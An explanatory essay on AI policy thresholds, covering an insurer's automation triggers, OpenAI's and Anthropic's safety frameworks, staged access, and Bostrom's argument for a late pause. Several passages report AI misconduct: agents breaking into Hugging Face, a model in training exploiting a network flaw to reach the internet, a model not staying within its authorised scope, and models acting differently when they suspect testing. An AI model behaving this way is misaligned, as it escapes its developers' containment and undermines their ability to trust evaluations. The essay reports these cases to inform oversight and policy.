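Sarma and colleagues advise governments to base security measures on demonstrated AI capabilities. They say governments can base changes to labour policy on measured effects on jobs and wages, but warn that AI could displace workers too suddenly for governments to observe the effect and then adjust.

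The insurer can use the same principle. A public benchmark is enough to justify trying a new model, which costs little. Giving the model authority over small claims should depend on the private test, and expanding that authority should depend on the full cost of the claims it has already settled. A large staff cut needs the strongest evidence, perhaps a year of results that includes at least one change of model, because it would be hard to reverse.

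Directors should revisit the forecast itself if certain triggers occur. Sarma and colleagues suggest two: AI completing multiweek software projects on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would undermine the case for long timelines. The 26% that Anthropic reported in August 2026 seems halfway to the second trigger, but it is the share of research that the company's AI "leads", which may not be the same as the share it substantially automates. A director who wants to use the 50% figure should first decide whose measurement will count.

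### Automatic responses and reviews

Sarma and colleagues doubt that such indicators should be "trip wires" that automatically trigger a response. AI has passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks that were meant to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute what they mean when AI crosses them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. They would instead use indicators to structure regular assessments.

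There is also a good case for binding commitments. People judge evidence badly when acting on it would be expensive, and a director who championed the claims system will find reasons to call a bad month unusual. If the board has agreed on a rule beforehand, the director has to argue openly for breaking it. The lack of response to past milestones is consistent with both this view and the sceptical one, since nobody had promised to act when AI reached them.

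The insurer should automatically return all claims to handlers whenever sampled errors exceed a limit, as long as it has enough handlers to take the work back. A false alarm would cost it much less than ignoring a real one. If the alarm is false and the system still gets 90% of claims right with a strong check, stopping wastes $17 a claim. If the alarm is real, and the system has fallen to 80% while the check catches only half of its mistakes, continuing wastes $173 a claim. Stopping is therefore the better choice if the chance that the alarm is real is more than about 9% (17/190).

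A test score of 90% should start a review with a fixed deadline. Automatically dismissing 100 handlers at that score would be reckless, because the test could be mistaken and the dismissals could do lasting damage. The board could also make "no cut" the default if it fails to decide, so that the dismissals don't go ahead because of a delay.

### Capability thresholds at OpenAI

Developers of frontier models face the same choice between automatic rules and judgment. Several have written safety policies that list dangerous capabilities in advance, along with the safeguards each one requires. OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework.

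On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could still release Astra, but had to strengthen its safeguards.

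OpenAI had started rewriting the framework two weeks earlier, after Astra neared the threshold and after OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that new monitoring increased the computing cost by about 20%. A company may have good reasons to revise its rules after an incident that exposes weaknesses nobody anticipated. But outsiders should worry when a developer changes a threshold just as its own model approaches it. They can't easily tell whether the developer is fixing a flaw in the rule or relaxing it to suit the model unless it publishes the old rule, the new one and the evidence for the change.

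OpenAI has since used staged access, giving a dangerous capability to a few trusted users first. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws that is rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI planned to extend access over the following weeks to everyone approved for its most advanced security programme. It gave that whole group immediate access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, an earlier, less capable model.

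The delay is useful because defenders can fix flaws before attackers get a similar tool. OpenAI says the model helped find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser and develop working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. Mozilla has begun releasing fixes for Firefox. A fix protects only those who install it, so a head start of a few weeks may be enough for a browser that updates itself but is probably too short for a hospital's old equipment.

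Staged access also depends on preventing others from copying the model. OpenAI reports more attempts to "distil" its models, which means training a cheaper model on their answers. If a rival can do this within months, the first stage cannot last much longer than that.

### Danger before release

A developer can't rely on release decisions alone, because a model may cause harm while the developer is still training it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, use by staff and release to customers. During research, OpenAI isolates the model in a restricted environment. Once staff use it, the model may need access to the internet, company messages and code, so OpenAI relies more on monitoring and training the model to behave well.

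IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, says the isolation failed in September, when a model in training exploited a faulty network setting and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a system that can stop a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. The system is a good way to act quickly, but someone or something must first notice that a stop is needed.

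Developers can also change course because of how a model behaves, whereas the "Critical" rating concerns what a model is able to do. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. A capable model that stays within its limits may be safer than a weaker one that doesn't, so developers need triggers for both capability and behaviour. An insurer that had planned its rollout around the October date would also have learned that a supplier's announcement is poor evidence of when a model will be available.

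Tests of behaviour can mislead because a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. Sometimes it behaves better in real use. RBC-Ukraine describes an OpenAI study in which models that reasoned more about being tested obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar test cases. OpenAI now combines fixed tests with observation of real use and with AI agents that search for bad behaviour. It has also begun requiring a "safety case", a structured argument that a model is safe enough, throughout training, and accepts that this slows releases.

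### Anthropic's thresholds and its pledge to pause

Anthropic once went further than OpenAI by pledging, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

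The argument for this change is that a lone pause may accomplish little. If Anthropic stopped for six months while less careful rivals continued, the world would get the same capabilities at about the same time from developers who took fewer precautions. The argument against it is that the exception applies when no developer has a significant lead, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners and a commitment is most needed.

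Anthropic still has thresholds, including the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In August, Anthropic said that its models had not reached this point. In November, METR published an assessment that estimated the speed-up at about two times, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on the assessment, interprets it as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

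A range of 1.3 to 3 falls on both sides of two, so checking the number against a rule can't settle this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that its index may exaggerate the real improvement and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If progress was slow then, "two years of progress" is less than it sounds.

When the measurement is this uncertain and the safeguards are worth having anyway, the developer should act before the central estimate reaches the threshold. The trigger formula leads to the same conclusion, because if better security takes a year to build, a company that starts when it crosses the threshold will be a year late.

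### Gradual release and holding back

Developers who favour gradual release argue that society learns about AI by using it. Laboratory staff can test only for problems they think of, and some failures are too rare to find in testing. If a model does something harmful once in a million uses, 10,000 test runs have a 1% chance of revealing it, while a million closely watched uses have a 63% chance. Gradual release also gives schools, courts and insurers time to adapt to weak systems before stronger ones arrive, whereas a developer that kept everything secret until it had superintelligence would force them to adapt all at once.

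This argument works best when the harm is small and the developer can withdraw the model. If one failure in a million uses could start an epidemic, society shouldn't learn about that risk from experience. Malicious users also learn from each release, and a popular product attracts money that speeds up the next one. A developer can't recall a model after publishing its weights, so it should need much stronger evidence to do that than to offer the same model through its own servers.

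Holding a model back will also widen the gap between what laboratories have and what the public understands, because the developer can still use the model internally to speed up research. Staged access reduces this problem if outside testers are among the first users and can publish what they find.

### Bostrom's case for a late pause

A developer that wants more time for safety work must also decide when to take it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues for moving quickly until AGI exists, then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because everyone now alive will eventually die without better medicine.

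His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 more years to live on average, and that successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by keeping their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it carries a chance x of killing everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x is below about 97%.

Waiting may be better than launching at once, because safety research lowers the risk. Let p₀ be the risk today, r the rate at which research reduces it, m₀ the yearly death rate now (1/40) and m₁ the rate after success (1/1,400). The best time to wait is

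t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The table applies it to several cases.

| Risk today | Research cuts risk by 2% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

The longest waits make sense when safety research moves at a moderate pace. Very slow research favours an early launch because waiting achieves little while people keep dying, and very fast research soon makes the launch safe.

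The formula also implies a level of risk at which to launch, (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), which doesn't depend on today's risk. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the formula implies that anyone who waits should launch once it has fallen to about 19%. Few people would accept a risk of human extinction that high, so the formula's assumptions need careful checking.

Bostrom then lets the speed of safety research vary over time. Before AGI exists, researchers must work on weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. Once they have AGI, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research, so he expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, and slower progress after that. The best pause in this version often lasts from a few months to a few years. Reaching AGI sooner can even be worthwhile, because the period of faster safety progress would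 start earlier.

In another version, the developer doesn't know how dangerous its system is and tests it each time research has cut the risk by a fifth. A system with a 10% risk fails a test 10% of the time, so it has a 59% chance of passing five in a row, compared with 33% for a system with a 20% risk and 0.03% for one with an 80% risk. The tests can therefore expose a very dangerous system, but they can't distinguish a fairly safe one from one twice as dangerous. Bostrom recommends launching when the evidence is good enough rather than on a fixed date, and notes that tests help only if decision-makers let the results change what they do.

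### Objections to the model

Bostrom's largest assumption is the moral one that only people who exist now count, so in his model human extinction is no worse than the deaths of everyone alive. He presents this as one perspective among several and leaves the others for later work. Anyone who thinks the survival of humanity matters in itself should wait longer than his tables suggest, perhaps much longer.

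People alive today also care about more than how long and how well they live. Many want their children to outlive them, and some would refuse a gamble with everyone's life on any terms. The surgery comparison obscures this objection, because a patient consents to an operation, while a developer would be choosing for eight billion people. The model also leaves out futures worse than death, such as permanent rule by whoever controls the AI.

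The answers depend heavily on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life on average, the highest acceptable risk in the simple calculation would fall from 97% to 33%. With a 50% risk today and research cutting it by 10% a year, the best wait would rise from 9.4 years to about 20, and the risk at launch would fall to 6%. Bostrom also finds that a life-extending medical breakthrough before deployment would lengthen the best pause, but he doesn't estimate how likely one is.

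The qualitative argument for pausing late is more persuasive than the numerical one because it assumes only that a month of safety work achieves more when researchers have the actual system. That seems likely, although the escape at OpenAI in September shows that having the system in the laboratory is itself dangerous. A late pause protects outsiders only if the laboratory can contain the model and prevent its theft.

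Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could backfire. An early pause that seems pointless could make people unwilling to pause later. Work could move to secret or military projects. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance suddenly when the pause ended, and society would have had less chance to adapt to weaker systems. A temporary pause could also become permanent, because those in charge might always find a reason to delay launching.

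He finds the fewest of these problems when the leading developer pauses, using some of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that any lead is now only a few months. The leader could use part of the most productive period for safety research, but its lead would run out well before the end of the year of fast progress that follows. To pause for longer, it would need its rivals to pause too, and a way to check that they had.
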